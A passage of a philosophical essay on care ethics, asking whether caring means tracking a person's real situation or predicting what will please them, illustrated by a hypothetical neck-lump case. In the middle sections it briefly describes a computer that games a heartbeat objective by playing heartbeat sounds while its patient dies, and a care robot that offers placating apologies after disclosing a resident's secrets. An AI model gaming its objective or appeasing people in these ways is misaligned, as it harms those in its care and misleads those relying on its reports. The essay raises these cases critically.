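# Caring for Someone: Responding to Their Actual Situation or Predicting What They Want

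## The question, and a test case that separates the answers

In ordinary use, care is both the concern one person has for another and the help that comes out of it. It has been a central subject of care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy, since the 1980s. A helper can go by the other person's situation or by a predicted response. The situation is how things actually are with that person, including their health, prospects, relationships and dangers, and what they want and value. The predicted response is how the helper expects them to react to the help, for instance with approval, relief or continued contact. Both usually lead to the same help, since hungry people tend to be pleased with food and ill people with treatment. They can lead to different help when someone would be happier with a false report than with a true one. The choice now also matters to engineers, because companies train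 AI systems partly on what users approve of.

### Ana's lump

In a hypothetical case, Ana finds a lump on the side of her neck and shows it to a friend who is a nurse. The friend can tell her it's nothing or tell her to see a doctor.

Suppose the lump looks either harmless or dangerous. Wilbur, Tran and Doobay (2026), in *Evaluation of Neck Masses in Adults*, say that 95% of neck masses are benign, and they make it a priority to find the malignant ones efficiently. The warning signs that Pynnonen, Gillespie, Roman and colleagues (2017) list in *Clinical Practice Guideline* include a firm texture, attachment to the surrounding tissue and a size above 1.5 centimetres. NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, a Scottish health board, has doctors refer a neck lump that lasts more than three weeks as a suspected cancer, with some latitude if an infection clearly caused it. Suppose, then, that the harmless-looking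 lump is small, soft and a few days old, in a woman with a cold, and that the dangerous-looking one is hard, does not move under the finger and has been there for two months.

Suppose also that Ana either dreads hospitals, so reassurance would please her, or has been worrying for days and wants somebody to take her seriously, so she would be pleased to hear that she should see a doctor. That makes four combinations.

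| The lump looks | Ana would be pleased by | Helper guided only by predicted response | Helper guided only by Ana's physical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | reassurance | "It's nothing" | "It's nothing" |
| harmless | being told to see a doctor | "See a doctor" | "It's nothing" |
| dangerous | reassurance | "It's nothing" | "See a doctor" |
| dangerous | being told to see a doctor | "See a doctor" | "See a doctor" |

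The helper who goes by predicted response changes her answer only when Ana's hopes change, while the helper who goes by Ana's condition changes hers only when the lump is different. They disagree in two of the four cases. If the lump is harmless and Ana wants a doctor, pleasing her leads to an unnecessary appointment, but if the lump is dangerous and she wants comfort, pleasing her could lead to her death.

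A helper tracks a fact when her help would change if the fact were different. This is a stricter standard than being right. A nurse might tell every friend with a neck lump that it is nothing, because people like to hear that. If her friends' lumps resemble the ones doctors see, she will be right about 95 times in 100, though the lumps have no influence on her answers. She will also be wrong whenever a lump is serious.

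The mathematician David Spivak gives a harsher example in *Who cares about a computation?* (2026), an essay on care and computing. A computer has charge of a patient, and its instructions define success as detecting a heartbeat. It could meet that requirement by installing a device that plays heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. A heartbeat is normally a good sign that a patient is alive, just as Ana's relief is normally a fair sign that her friend has helped her. Either sign becomes unreliable when somebody can produce it without keeping the patient alive or helping Ana.

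Both of Ana's helpers are guessing, even the one who aims at her health. Fine-needle aspiration, in which a doctor draws cells out of the lump for testing, has a sensitivity of 90% by Wilbur and colleagues' figures, so it misses about one malignancy in ten. A nurse who can only feel the lump will do worse. The helpers differ in what they are guessing about, and therefore in what would count as a mistake. If Ana goes home happy, the helper who aimed at her happiness knows the guess was right, but the helper who aimed at her health still needs the biopsy result.

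In good medical practice, clinicians tell even low-risk patients which changes should bring them back, as Pynnonen and colleagues recommend. Ana's friend could similarly say that the lump looks harmless but should be checked if it's still there in two weeks. The advice would then still depend on what happens to the lump after the conversation ends.

### What Ana wants is also a fact about Ana

The two helpers in the table are caricatures, and they obscure the fact that Ana's preferences are part of her situation. A preference is a person's ranking of one state of affairs above another. It may be one she states, one her choices reveal, or one she would have if she knew more (the differences matter later). In each case, Ana's preference is a fact about her, as much as the size of the lump is, so a helper who examined only her neck would miss part of her situation.

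Medical advice sometimes treats the patient's state of mind as a reason in this way. The NHS advice page *Lumps* tells people to see a GP if a lump is still there after two weeks or if they are worried, so worry alone is enough. If the lump looks harmless but Ana is worried, a friend who considered her whole situation might well send her to the doctor, without pretending that the lump looked bad.

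Preferences also differ from predicted responses. Ana may want the truth and still burst into tears when she hears it. A friend who foresees the tears knows something about how Ana will react, but very little about what she would choose. Needs differ from both. A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not she knows about it or wants it. If the lump is malignant, Ana needs treatment even on a day when she wants only to be left alone.

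So "go by the situation" and "go by what she wants" are not opposites. Everyone in this debate agrees that a person's wants count, but they disagree about what should govern when her wants favor one response and the other facts about her favor another.

In a more difficult version of the case, the lump is hard and fixed. Before her friend can speak, Ana says, "If it's bad, I don't want to know."

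Ana has now stated a preference, so her friend is no longer guessing at her mood, and overriding that preference for her own good would be paternalism. But it isn't clear what she has asked for. She might mean that she doesn't want to hear the word "cancer" tonight. She might be assuming, perhaps wrongly, that nothing could be done. Or she may have nursed a parent through chemotherapy, thought about it for years, and mean exactly what she said. A helper who cared only about the lump would ignore her request. One who cared only about keeping her calm might lie and say that all is well, which is different from not telling her and isn't what she asked for. The friend could compromise by saying, "I won't say what I think, but please get it looked at," but Ana would probably guess what her friend thinks.

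Families face the same difficulty with ageing parents. In *The Social Science of Caregiving*, Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025) ask what a carer should do about a father who insists on eating meals that are bad for him, or on staying in a house that may no longer be safe. They distinguish three things a carer may aim for: the person's objective well-being, the person's own view of their best interests, and the person's autonomy, which means supplying resources and letting the person pursue their own goals. For Ana's friend, these aims would mean, respectively, getting the lump treated, keeping quiet as asked, and making sure Ana knows that treatment may exist before she decides whether she still prefers not to hear.

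### Three questions that get mixed up

People who argue about cases like this are often answering different questions. Some are asking what the word "care" means, others what helpers owe the people they help, and others which policy helps people most over many cases.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* reports that critics find care ethics ambiguous. Some of the ambiguity comes from using "care" for both an attitude and an activity. Caring about someone is an attitude. In *Care Ethics*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins writes that to care about something is for it to matter to you, so that how you believe things are going with it influences your feelings, desires, decisions and attention. Caregiving is an activity, such as cooking, washing or driving someone to the clinic. Either can occur without much of the other. Collins imagines a social worker, Wanda, who keeps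 up an old man's house because it is her job but cares about him only mildly. Ana's brother might lie awake worrying about the lump and never call.

Writers draw the line in different places. For Nel Noddings, one of the founders of care ethics, "caring for" requires a direct encounter with a person who responds, while "caring about" is the thinner concern one can have for distant strangers. Her example of caring about, which *Two Concepts of Caring* (Noddings, 1999) repeats from her first book, is sending five dollars to hunger relief and moving on to other things. She came to think she had underrated caring about, since it may be the foundation of justice, but she still ranks it below caring for.

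These differences affect what we can say about Ana. Collins sets a low bar for a caring action, requiring only that the helper intend to serve some interest she believes the other has. On this account, a boy who wraps a rock in a blanket and hushes people so that it can sleep is caring for the rock, but badly, because rocks have no interests. By the same reasoning, a nurse who calls a dangerous lump harmless because she sincerely believes Ana needs peace of mind is caring for Ana, though very badly.

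For Noddings, a caring relation also requires that the person cared for recognise the care. Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, objects that this makes care all or nothing, and argues that an unrecognised act can still be care to some degree. Suppose the nurse sends Ana to a doctor and Ana, furious, stops speaking to her. Noddings would deny that the two now have a caring relation, Collins would still classify the advice as a caring action, and Bennett would allow that some care took place. All three could still think the nurse did the right thing. Bennett traces such disputes to the fact that philosophers often keep the everyday meaning of "care" and add to it, without always saying so.

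Showing that an act was caring therefore doesn't settle what the helper owed. Edwards (2009) describes a father whose treatment of his son comes from care but strikes other parents as cruel, and the care does not make the treatment defensible. Results don't settle what helpers owe either. Collins compares two people who each drive an injured dog to the vet, one of whom gets stuck in traffic and arrives too late. The dog that arrived in time got better care, but both drivers had equally good reason to set out and deserve equal praise. A nurse who examines Ana's lump properly but wrongly judges it harmless is like the driver who got stuck in traffic. The comparison doesn't extend to a nurse who never examined the lump because she could see that Ana wanted comfort, even if it turns out to be a cyst.

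More facts would not end every disagreement about what helpers owe, either. Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, imagines a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. Two people who care about him could agree on everything else about him and his book and still disagree about whether the belief is good for him. Darwall concludes that to call something good for a person is to claim something about what one ought to want for that person. If he is right, a helper could know Ana's situation completely and still have to ask whether an evening of false calm would benefit her.

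The question about policy is largely empirical, and its answer can differ from the answer to the question about ideals. A friend with no medical training might do better to act on Ana's worry than on the friend's own opinion of the lump. A nurse who sends everyone to hospital may find that people stop showing her their symptoms. Someone could believe that helpers should ideally serve a person's real good, and still want most helpers to follow stated wishes because people are bad at judging what is good for others. Someone could also believe that the whole point of helping is to satisfy preferences, and think that helpers who seek approval do this poorly.

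### The main positions

Care ethicists ask the helper to attend closely to a particular person and respond to that person's needs, but they also care about what the person wants. In *The caring relation in teaching*, Noddings (2012) distinguishes the needs a person expresses from those a carer assumes, and proposes that we treat others "as they would have done unto them". In *Caring in education*, Noddings adds that a carer need not approve of everything the other person wants.

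Spivak holds that caring for someone means staying answerable to their actual condition, beyond any particular model, measurement or goal. In his talk slides, *Achieving Answerability* (2026), he uses "answerable to" to mean "will listen for and accommodate".

Darwall holds that a person's good is what we should want for her insofar as we care for her, which may differ from what she prefers. A depressed person, for example, may prefer to stay in bed and think his own welfare isn't worth bothering about.

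Defenders of preference satisfaction hold that helping people means getting them what they want, or would want if they knew the facts. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, presents a psychological version of this view. It proposes that at least part of what people call love consists in simulating what another person would want and valuing that outcome for its own sake. For example, someone who likes chocolate is glad to see a vanilla-lover get vanilla. The essay allows that one may sometimes still want to override the other person's preferences. The hypothesis concerns what the other person wants, which in Ana's case could be very different from whatever would make her smile.

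Theorists of manipulation look at the means as well as the outcome. Many would say that a nurse who got Ana to the clinic by making up a story about a dead cousin had wronged her, even if the doctors there saved her life.

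## Care as attention and response to need

Care ethicists usually describe good care as a process in which the helper notices a need, takes responsibility for meeting it, does the work well enough to help, and finds out how the other person received the help. In *Moral Boundaries*, the political theorist Joan Tronto sets out these four phases, which she developed with Berenice Fisher, and pairs each with a moral quality: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Care can fail at any phase, and a helper who is good at one may be bad at another.

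### Paying attention

Much of what care ethicists say about attention goes back to the French philosopher Simone Weil. She describes attention as a kind of waiting, in which a person suspends her own thoughts and lets the other person in. *Care Ethics, Caregiving and Global Caring* quotes her as writing that the soul "empties itself of all its own contents" to do this. The same work argues that nobody can really empty their soul, but people can put their own projects aside and quiet their values until they have heard what the other person is going through. Tronto also thinks Weil exaggerates, since language already shapes thought, but she keeps the ideal for the first phase of care.

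Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, calls this attention engrossment. She imagines a teacher who loves mathematics and has a student who is doing badly and says he hates it. The teacher naturally wants to get the boy to love mathematics too, and she has evidence for this plan, because students who enjoy a subject tend to do better. Noddings thinks the teacher is projecting her own reality onto the boy and has turned him into an object of study and manipulation. An engrossed teacher would first ask what it's like to find mathematics bleak, scary and boring, and what reason someone who felt that way could have for learning it. The boy may find his own reason or honestly reject the subject, and she won't be disappointed in him if he rejects it.

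Engrossment need not be intense, and it can lie dormant for long periods. But it must be "not merely diagnostic", as Noddings puts it elsewhere, meaning that the carer must do more than measure the person against an existing ideal. For example, a doctor could examine Ana's neck perfectly without noticing that Ana is terrified.

The best-known example of attention comes from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who took the term from Weil. In "The Idea of Perfection", reprinted in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), a mother-in-law thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but unpolished, pert and tiresomely juvenile. She hides this opinion completely and behaves beautifully to her. Murdoch then supposes the young woman has emigrated or died, so nothing the mother-in-law does can affect her any more. The mother-in-law reflects that she herself is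 old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple instead of vulgar, and youthful instead of juvenile.

Murdoch holds that the mother-in-law has done something morally important, though her outward behaviour hasn't changed. She had treated her daughter-in-law kindly from the start but hadn't looked at her fairly, and no survey of the daughter-in-law's satisfaction with her would have detected this.

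Murdoch saw a weakness in the example. The mother-in-law might be deluding herself, since it would be pleasant to believe that her son had married well. Her jealousy gives her a reason to distrust her old opinion, but it doesn't prove the new one. If the daughter-in-law really were spiteful, looking at her justly should eventually lead the mother-in-law to see that. Murdoch wanted the mother-in-law's gaze to be both just and loving, and without justice it's hard to tell attention from wishful thinking.

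Tronto treats ignorance of other people's needs as a moral failing. She follows Hannah Arendt in seeing the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann as a man so absorbed in his career that he could not grasp what he was doing. Her everyday example is a boss who orders his staff to come in half an hour early the next day, knowing that some of the women have children to look after. She thinks this is worse than his failure to understand what cuts to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, would do to single parents, because his own actions so directly affect the needs he ignores at work. She adds that people whose own needs go unmet may have little attention left for anyone else.

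### From attention to competent help

A friend could attend to Ana all evening without getting her to a doctor. In Noddings's account, engrossment leads to motivational displacement, in which the carer's motives shift toward the other person's needs and aims, and she feels that she must act, much as she would for herself. Her reasons then concern both what the other person wants and "the objective elements of his problematic situation". She wants to please him for his sake, not for his gratitude. Noddings is suspicious of parents who always do whatever brings their child immediate pleasure, because they may mainly want credit for caring. She has the same suspicion about a Mr Smith, who never visits, writes to or telephones his elderly mother, but who might defend himself by pointing out that he pays for her nursing home.

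Tronto calls taking on a need "responsibility" and distinguishes it from obligation. Obligations come from promises, agreements and formal duties, so someone who asks only about obligations may well conclude that she owes nothing. Responsibility can arise because a person helped to cause the need, or because nobody else will meet it. Some Europeans rescued Jews in the Second World War for the second reason. If Ana's friend saw a hard lump and said nothing because lumps were the family's business, she would have been attentive but not responsible.

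The help also has to work. Tronto imagines an underfunded school that orders a man who knows no mathematics to teach it. He does his best, and blaming him seems harsh. But if good intentions are enough, the people who assigned him can say they have taken care of mathematics even though the children still don't learn any. Eva Kittay, a philosopher who writes about disability and dependency, gives a starker example. As Bennett retells it, someone waters a plant from a nearby glass of clear liquid, but the liquid is vinegar and the plant dies.

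Mayeroff (1971), in *On Caring*, treats knowledge as part of caring. He thinks that caring for a person means helping them grow, which takes more than warm regard. The carer must know who the other person is, what they need, what they can and can't do, and what would help them, as well as her own limits. Some of this knowledge is hard to put into words. We know more about a good friend than we could say, and a man may know a lot about the theory of teaching without being able to teach. Mayeroff also expects carers to learn from results. For example, a teacher explains an idea, checks whether the student has understood, and tries another way if not.

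Mayeroff also lists honesty, by which he means more than not lying. An honest carer tries to see the other person as they are, not as she would like them to be, and she takes unpleasant facts seriously because otherwise she loses touch with the person. She can still be wrong, but she stays open to correction because, Mayeroff argues, wanting to help works against having any stake in a distorted picture. That seems too optimistic. A mother who desperately wants to help her son can also desperately want to believe that he isn't drinking. Still, if she goes on believing it, her help will be worse.

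### What the cared-for contributes

In Tronto's last phase, the person receiving care responds to it. The helper's virtue here is responsiveness, which requires her to consider the other person's position as that person expresses it, not just imagine herself in it. Tronto connects this with vulnerability. People who need care are vulnerable to those who give it, and carers may start to assume that they get to define the needs. A helper may notice the problem, take it on and work skilfully, but still fail at responsiveness because she has stopped checking with the person she is helping.

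Noddings gives the cared-for a larger part, since she counts a relation as caring only if that person recognises the care. A student might show this recognition without thanks, by smiling, asking another question or going back to a project with more energy. Noddings compares this to the view that nobody has taught until somebody has learned, and cites Aristotle for the idea that one process can reach its fulfilment in another. If the cared-for is paranoid and can't believe that anyone cares for him, Noddings accepts that the carer may be entirely blameless and can still say that she cares for him. She denies only that the two have a fully caring relation. Bennett's charge that Noddings treats care as all or nothing is therefore a little unfair, although it fits what she says about the relation.

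Kittay goes further in an interview with Potma, *The completion of care as taking up of another’s actions as care*, where she says that what a carer does is not care until the other person takes it up as care. If parents tell themselves that their children will thank them later and the children don't, Kittay says, then maybe it wasn't care. She thinks the body can take up care even when a person is unconscious and can't endorse anything. Her model is an episode with her disabled daughter, Sesha. A caregiver named Peggy was trying to get Sesha to do exercises a therapist had recommended, but Sesha was ignoring her. Peggy followed Sesha's gaze and realised that she was watching a leaf fall.

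On Kittay's account, care should respond to a person's genuine needs and legitimate wants. The purpose of meeting needs is the person's flourishing, for that person's own sake. A want is legitimate if the carer can satisfy it without acting immorally, harming others or taking on an unjust burden. Sesha did not need to see the leaf land, but her interest in it was a legitimate want, and Peggy cared for her better after noticing it. Mayeroff's definition has trouble with people like Sesha. He says that if brain damage has left someone unable to grow in any meaningful sense, we may comfort him but cannot care for him in the sense of helping him grow. In *The ethics of care*, Kittay (2020) similarly objects that theories built on choice leave out many people whose impairments make choosing difficult.

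Scholars disagree about whether care needs this uptake. Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, explains that Kittay hopes to rule out paternalistic good care by definition, by requiring the person's endorsement, at least implicitly. Engster argues that this attempt runs into serious problems. Bennett points out that doctors can cure a comatose patient's pneumonia without the patient ever knowing, and that the vinegar case doesn't carry over to people, because a person can recognise a failed effort as kind and benefit from it. People also fake their responses. Noddings herself describes someone who feels uncared for but responds warmly anyway, which she calls "ethical heroism".

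Faking is a serious problem for the view that recognition makes an act caring. A helper can win recognition by flattery, and if she sought it for its own sake, she would again be acting on a predicted response. It's safer to treat the response as evidence of whether the care met the need, which a third party can sometimes judge too. This is roughly Tronto's view as Bennett reads her. Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, objects on similar grounds to institutions that measure care by customer satisfaction. She mentions nursing surveys that only the patient may fill in, although a relative may have seen just as much.

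### Needing and wanting

All of these writers rely on a distinction between needs and wants, whose logic the philosopher David Wiggins analyzed in "Claims of Need" (1985). Unlike wanting something, needing it does not depend on how a person thinks of it.

Suppose Ana has a lump in her neck. She dreads seeing the cancer surgeon but is happy to see the neck specialist her friend recommended, not knowing that both are Dr Osei. Whether she wants to see Dr Osei depends on which description we use, and no further fact about Dr Osei will settle it. But if the lump is malignant and only Dr Osei can remove it in time, Ana needs to see her under either description, because both refer to the same woman.

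In general, if someone needs a thing, she needs it however it is described, but she may want it under one description and not under another. So the friend can make Ana want the appointment by choosing how to describe it, but she can't make Ana need it that way. A helper who aims only at satisfying wants has some control over the wants she is trying to satisfy, which is a good reason to be careful about letting her judge her own success.

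Not all needs are weighty. In "Necessity and Desire" (1984), Harry Frankfurt pointed out that we need things for some end. Someone who wants to row across a lake for fun needs a boat, but that need matters no more than the wish behind it. A need has a special claim on others when the person will be harmed if it isn't met, whatever she wants. Wiggins similarly defines the most serious needs as things a person will be harmed without in every realistic and morally acceptable way events could unfold.

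Needs can still depend on a person's mind. A child may need somebody to sit with her because she is frightened. But her fear is a fact about her, and she has the need whatever we call the person who sits with her.

### From need to truth

These points suggest an argument that good care has to follow the truth:

1. Care responds to a person's needs.
2. What a person needs depends on facts about her and her circumstances, and not on what she or her helper believes about them.
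3. Nobody can respond to a need without being guided, directly or indirectly, by the facts it depends on.
4. So care must be guided by those facts.

Some philosophers come close to defining care as a response to need. In *Towards an Aristotelian Theory of Care*, Steyl (2019) defines care minimally as response or responsiveness to need, and treats caring actions as ones that aim to meet needs connected with a person's flourishing. Since the action only has to aim at meeting those needs, a carer who fails through bad luck has still cared.

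But people also care for each other in ways that nobody needs. A man who drives across town for the lemon cake his sister likes is caring for her, though she would come to no harm without it. Everyone may need to have some wants indulged, but nobody needs that particular cake, and counting every want as a need would erase the distinction between them. I would rather say, with Kittay, that care responds to needs and also to some wants.

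<br>

Granting this does not change the argument much. The brother has to get his sister's tastes right, so care must still be guided by facts, including facts about what the person wants. A defender of preference satisfaction could accept this version. It also does not rank wants and needs when they conflict, as they do when Ana's lump is hard and she wants to hear nothing about it. The argument does count against a helper who goes by predicted response, but only if it specifies that the facts guiding care must be those that the person's needs and wants depend on. "Be guided by facts" is too loose, because it is also a fact that Ana will smile.

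Another objection to the claim that needs depend on facts is that people disagree about what counts as a need. Tronto observes in *Moral Boundaries* that such disputes almost always occur within a culture, and in her later paper she asks whether the person, a professional, an impartial observer or a philosopher with a theory should decide. She concludes that an institution that presumes needs are fixed will probably do harm. Disagreement alone doesn't show that no answer is correct, but some of it is about what counts as harm, which measurement can't settle. It is a medical fact whether Ana's tumour will kill her, but whether losing some of her vocal range to surgery would be a serious harm depends on whether she sings and how much singing matters to her. A person's needs therefore depend on the facts and on a judgment about what would be bad for that person, and the person's own values are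 among the facts that bear on that judgment.

Carers can also be guided by facts that other people found out, as most of us are when we follow a doctor's instructions. A father who feeds his baby by the clock doesn't know whether she is hungry at two o'clock, but she thrives. He is relying on a schedule that someone drew up by observing babies, and a decent father drops it when she is ill. Someone who meets a need by pure luck has done the person good, but it would be odd to say that he was responding to the need.

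Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion concerns only what guides the carer, not what she says. Ana's friend might understand the situation exactly, judge that Ana needs one quiet night before the bad news, and lie to her. Mayeroff would object, because he thinks a carer must not leave a significant gap between what she says and what she feels. But his objection relies on a further claim about honesty, which doesn't follow from the argument from need.

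### When the cared-for denies the need

Noddings distinguishes expressed needs, which arise in the person being cared for as wants or desires, from inferred needs, which the carer works out from her own framework. A need the person doesn't feel is still inferred, even if the carer has carefully studied the person's condition and resources.

Noddings distrusts carers who rely on inference. In her paper on teaching, she describes conscientious teachers who work hard for what they assume their students need. Their students remember them saying, "Some day you'll thank me for this!" She calls these teachers "virtue carers" and thinks their efforts often misfire. Yet she doesn't want teachers to ignore the curriculum, and she accepts that carers must sometimes take the risk of inferring a need. Nelsen (2009), in *Caring as an Epistemic Relationship*, quotes her advice for such cases. The carer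 should start a conversation that leads to a decision both can more or less live with, rather than impose the need or simply accept the first refusal.

Nelsen discusses a case from the philosopher Raja Halwani in which a woman clings to the goal of saving her marriage after her husband begins to abuse her verbally and psychologically. Her friend can see that he neither loves nor respects her. Halwani argues that Noddings's theory requires carers to promote the goals of the cared-for, so the friend would have to support the marriage. He takes this as a reason to reject the theory. But Noddings lets carers refuse to support a project if they do so in a way that maintains the relation.

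Suppose, though, that the woman treats every doubt about her husband as proof that her friend doesn't care. On Noddings's account, they no longer have a caring relation, however well the friend understands the danger. Noddings accepts this, and says that the friend's caring may be at its height as a virtue even though the caring relation has lapsed. This leaves the friend without guidance from the relation when the woman may need her most.

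Nelsen tries to find guidance within care ethics. Drawing on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, he argues that recognising an act as caring involves a judgment about the intention behind it, and that anyone's judgment can be mistaken. The woman may be wrong to think that her friend doesn't care, and the friend may be wrong about the marriage, so they should work out together what care requires. On this view, the friend can go on acting from care after the woman has rejected her, but she gets no guidance on what to do if the woman stops discussing this with her and asks for help moving back in with her husband.

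## What it means to be answerable to someone's situation

Philosophers use "answerable" in two senses. A helper is answerable to a person if that person may demand her reasons and she owes a reply. She is answerable to the facts if she would change her beliefs and aims when the facts went against them. Suppose the woman in Halwani's case asks her friend, "Why do you keep criticizing my husband?" The friend owes her an answer because it is the woman's marriage. The friend's opinion of the husband also has to fit how he behaves, whether or not the woman ever asks.

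A helper can be answerable by keeping track of someone's condition or by answering their questions, and may do one without the other. A surgeon may follow every change in her patient's condition but refuse to explain anything, while a healer may patiently answer questions about a treatment whose results he has never checked.

### Answerable to the facts

The philosopher John Haugeland asked what it takes to be wrong about something. In *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, Jackman explains Haugeland's answer with an observer who sees a cow in the distance and takes it for a deer. When he gets closer, he judges it to be a cow. The two judgments conflict only if he also insists that deer don't turn into cows, since otherwise the animal might have changed. Once he insists on that, the closer sighting counts against the distant one, and he can discover his mistake.

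Carers need the same insistence. A man tells his daughter that he is eating well, but his trousers have started falling down. She could believe him and buy him a belt. If she insists that people who eat well don't lose that much weight for no reason, she has to find out whether he is skipping meals or ill. Haugeland thought people must be committed to such principles, because anyone who gave them up at the first conflict would never find an error. He also thought they must be prepared to give up a whole way of understanding things if it kept failing. He called this attitude "giving a damn", and *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) interprets it as a capacity for taking responsibility.

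Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing whom Haugeland influenced, used a similar idea to distinguish two kinds of intelligence. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith calls the calculation that computers excel at "reckoning". He uses "judgment" for dispassionate, deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's tribute to him, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his view that a system must distinguish appearance from reality and also "must care about the difference". Smith predicted in 2019 that no existing approach to AI would lead to genuine intelligence. His distinction doesn't depend on that prediction, and it also applies to people. A nurse can add up a patient's risk score correctly and still show poor judgment by sending him home when he is grey and sweating.

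Jackman finds a gap in Haugeland's account, on which the observer's sightings can be mistaken but the basic standards he checks them against can only prove unworkable. If all cats turned out to be robots, Haugeland would have to say that there were never any cats. Jackman thinks it's more natural to say that there were cats all along and we had been wrong about them.

This matters for care because helpers have basic standards too. Imagine a father who takes it for granted that a good life for his son means running the family shop. When he sees that his son is miserable behind the counter, he concludes that the boy needs more training or a holiday. Suppose the father eventually gives up the plan. If Jackman is right, the father can say that he was wrong about what was good for his son, and not only that he now goes by a different standard.

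### The heartbeat and the sound generator

Spivak makes this openness about goals part of care. He proposes that caring about something means seeing a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and trying to stay faithful to that possibility. The carer keeps finding out how the thing actually is. She may learn that she had misunderstood it, that her way of measuring no longer shows how it is doing, or that she was aiming at the wrong result.

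When the computer in Spivak's example plays heartbeat sounds while its patient dies, the measurement has failed, even though the computer has followed its instructions. He connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target.

An engineer would naturally add a condition, such as requiring the sound to come from the patient's chest. But then the computer could keep blood moving through a body whose brain had died. If the engineer also required brain activity, the computer could keep the patient alive in constant pain. Someone who cared for the patient might not have a better list of conditions. But if she heard about the sound generator, she would run to the bedside, because the sound mattered to her only as a sign of how the patient was. In Spivak's words, "no particular objective exhausts what they are answerable to."

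The example shows that one crude objective fails, and the engineer's repairs suggest that many better ones would fail too. Some very long objective that nobody has managed to write down might still capture everything good for the patient. Spivak could accept this and keep most of his point, because people can often see that a goal has gone wrong before they can state a better one. Their care therefore can't consist in following a goal they have already stated.

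In slides for an Oxford seminar, Scot Rousse (2025), a colleague of Spivak's, makes a similar complaint about "values". He thinks that when people turn what they care about into a list of values, they forget that the list is provisional, and the list can detach them from the care it came from. A daughter might decide that her father's independence is what matters, and keep defending it long after he has become lonely and wants to move in with her.

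### Answerable to a person

Stephen Darwall's book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) begins with a man standing on your foot. You could try to make him see that your pain is bad and that he is well placed to end it. That would give him a reason to move, but it's the same sort of reason any bystander would have to push him off. You could also tell him to get off because it's your foot. You would then be claiming the authority to demand that he move and to hold him to it.

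Darwall distinguishes care, which is concern for a person's welfare, from respect, which recognises her authority to make claims. If Ana's friend secretly booked her a clinic appointment, the friend might be thinking only of Ana's welfare, but Ana could still object that the decision wasn't her friend's to make. So on Darwall's view, a helper can care a great deal about someone without being answerable to her. Tronto, who makes responsiveness a phase of care, would probably say that the friend had cared badly. Darwall and Tronto disagree about what care includes, but either could tell the friend to ask Ana first.

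According to Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, people may demand an explanation for an action if it affects their interests, or sometimes if they have another good reason. For example, if a nurse hurts one resident of a care home, the other residents may ask why, because they have to be able to trust the nurse.

A person can be answerable for something without being to blame for it. Kropf imagines a robot that bumps into a nurse, Ben, who then bumps into a patient, Eva, causing her to spill hot coffee and injure herself. Eva didn't see the robot, and she is entitled to ask Ben for an explanation. When he tells her what happened, she has good reason not to blame him. If only people who acted intentionally had to explain themselves, Eva would need to know Ben's intentions before she could ask about them.

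Kropf thinks a good explanation must be sincere and appeal to moral standards that other people could accept. Someone who says she hurts people because it's fun may be sincere, but her explanation doesn't excuse her.

He then applies this to a robot called NAO, which leads a group discussion in a care home and reveals personal information about a resident called Tom. Kropf argues that Tom may demand an explanation from NAO, although it makes no sense to hold a robot accountable as we would a human. The priorities that guide NAO's behaviour can serve as reasons, but it can be sincere only in the minimal sense that its outputs reliably reflect the processes that guide it. Kropf suggests that it could say, "I'm sorry Tom," or display, "I didn't mean to make you angry."

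These are poor answers, even by Kropf's minimal standard. A robot could produce the same words whenever somebody looked upset, whatever had caused the disclosure. Tom presumably wants to know why NAO revealed his secrets and whether it will do so again. If NAO apologises because apologies calm people down, it is acting on a prediction of how he will respond. Its answer reflects the processes behind the disclosure only if different processes would have led to a different answer.

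Nursing researchers at the University of Pennsylvania are more sceptical about machines. They hold that AI may simulate compassion but cannot care "in the moral sense", and that it should support human moral deliberation without replacing it (*Nurses human moral agency irreplaceable in the era of artificial intelligence*, Penn Almanac, 2026). Tigard (2021) argues in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* that when we can't get answers from the devices we deal with, we lose a connection that matters in ordinary life, so some of our demands for answers are worth satisfying. Tom could have both an accurate explanation from the robot and a member of staff who takes responsibility for having put the robot in the room.

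Some people can't demand reasons from anyone. A baby can't ask her parents why they changed her medicine. But they are still answerable for her, because she may ask them when she is older, and a doctor or grandparent may ask now. (Alasdair MacIntyre, in *Dependent Rational Animals*, wants friends to act as proxies for those who cannot speak for themselves.)

### Why each kind of answerability needs the other

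Haugeland describes a person's commitment to getting things right as a stance she takes for herself, with no authority behind it except its own. In *Commitment*, Crowell quotes the philosopher Joseph Rouse, who borrows an image from Kierkegaard to object that a commitment whose authority comes only from the person who makes it is like a monarch in a country where revolution is legitimate. Crowell defends Haugeland by arguing that nothing could bind us unless we could bind ourselves, but a carer who answers only to herself can still easily excuse herself from her commitment.

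Bennett Helm makes a related point in *Giving a Damn*, a 2017 collection of essays on Haugeland's work. A chess player could make up new rules for the pieces and claim that his moves were correct by those rules. Helm argues that to rule this out, we must be "answerable to each other", so that nobody can escape criticism by claiming to live in a different world. Carers sometimes make up their own standards too. A man whose mother has stopped leaving the house may say that she is doing well, because by "well" he means that she hasn't had a fall. More facts about her falls won't correct him, but his sister or his mother could ask why he cares only about falls.

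But other people's agreement doesn't guarantee the truth either. Haugeland saw "a fatal flaw" in any account of objectivity that leaves no room for everyone to be consistently wrong about something. A whole family, including the grandmother, may agree that her poor memory is just old age when she has an underactive thyroid that a doctor could treat. However long they discuss it, she still needs a blood test to find out.

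### How much truth does care require?

The claim that care must follow the truth could mean at least three things:

1. The helper must be right about the person's situation.
2. The helper must act on good evidence about it.
3. The helper must be open to correction about it.

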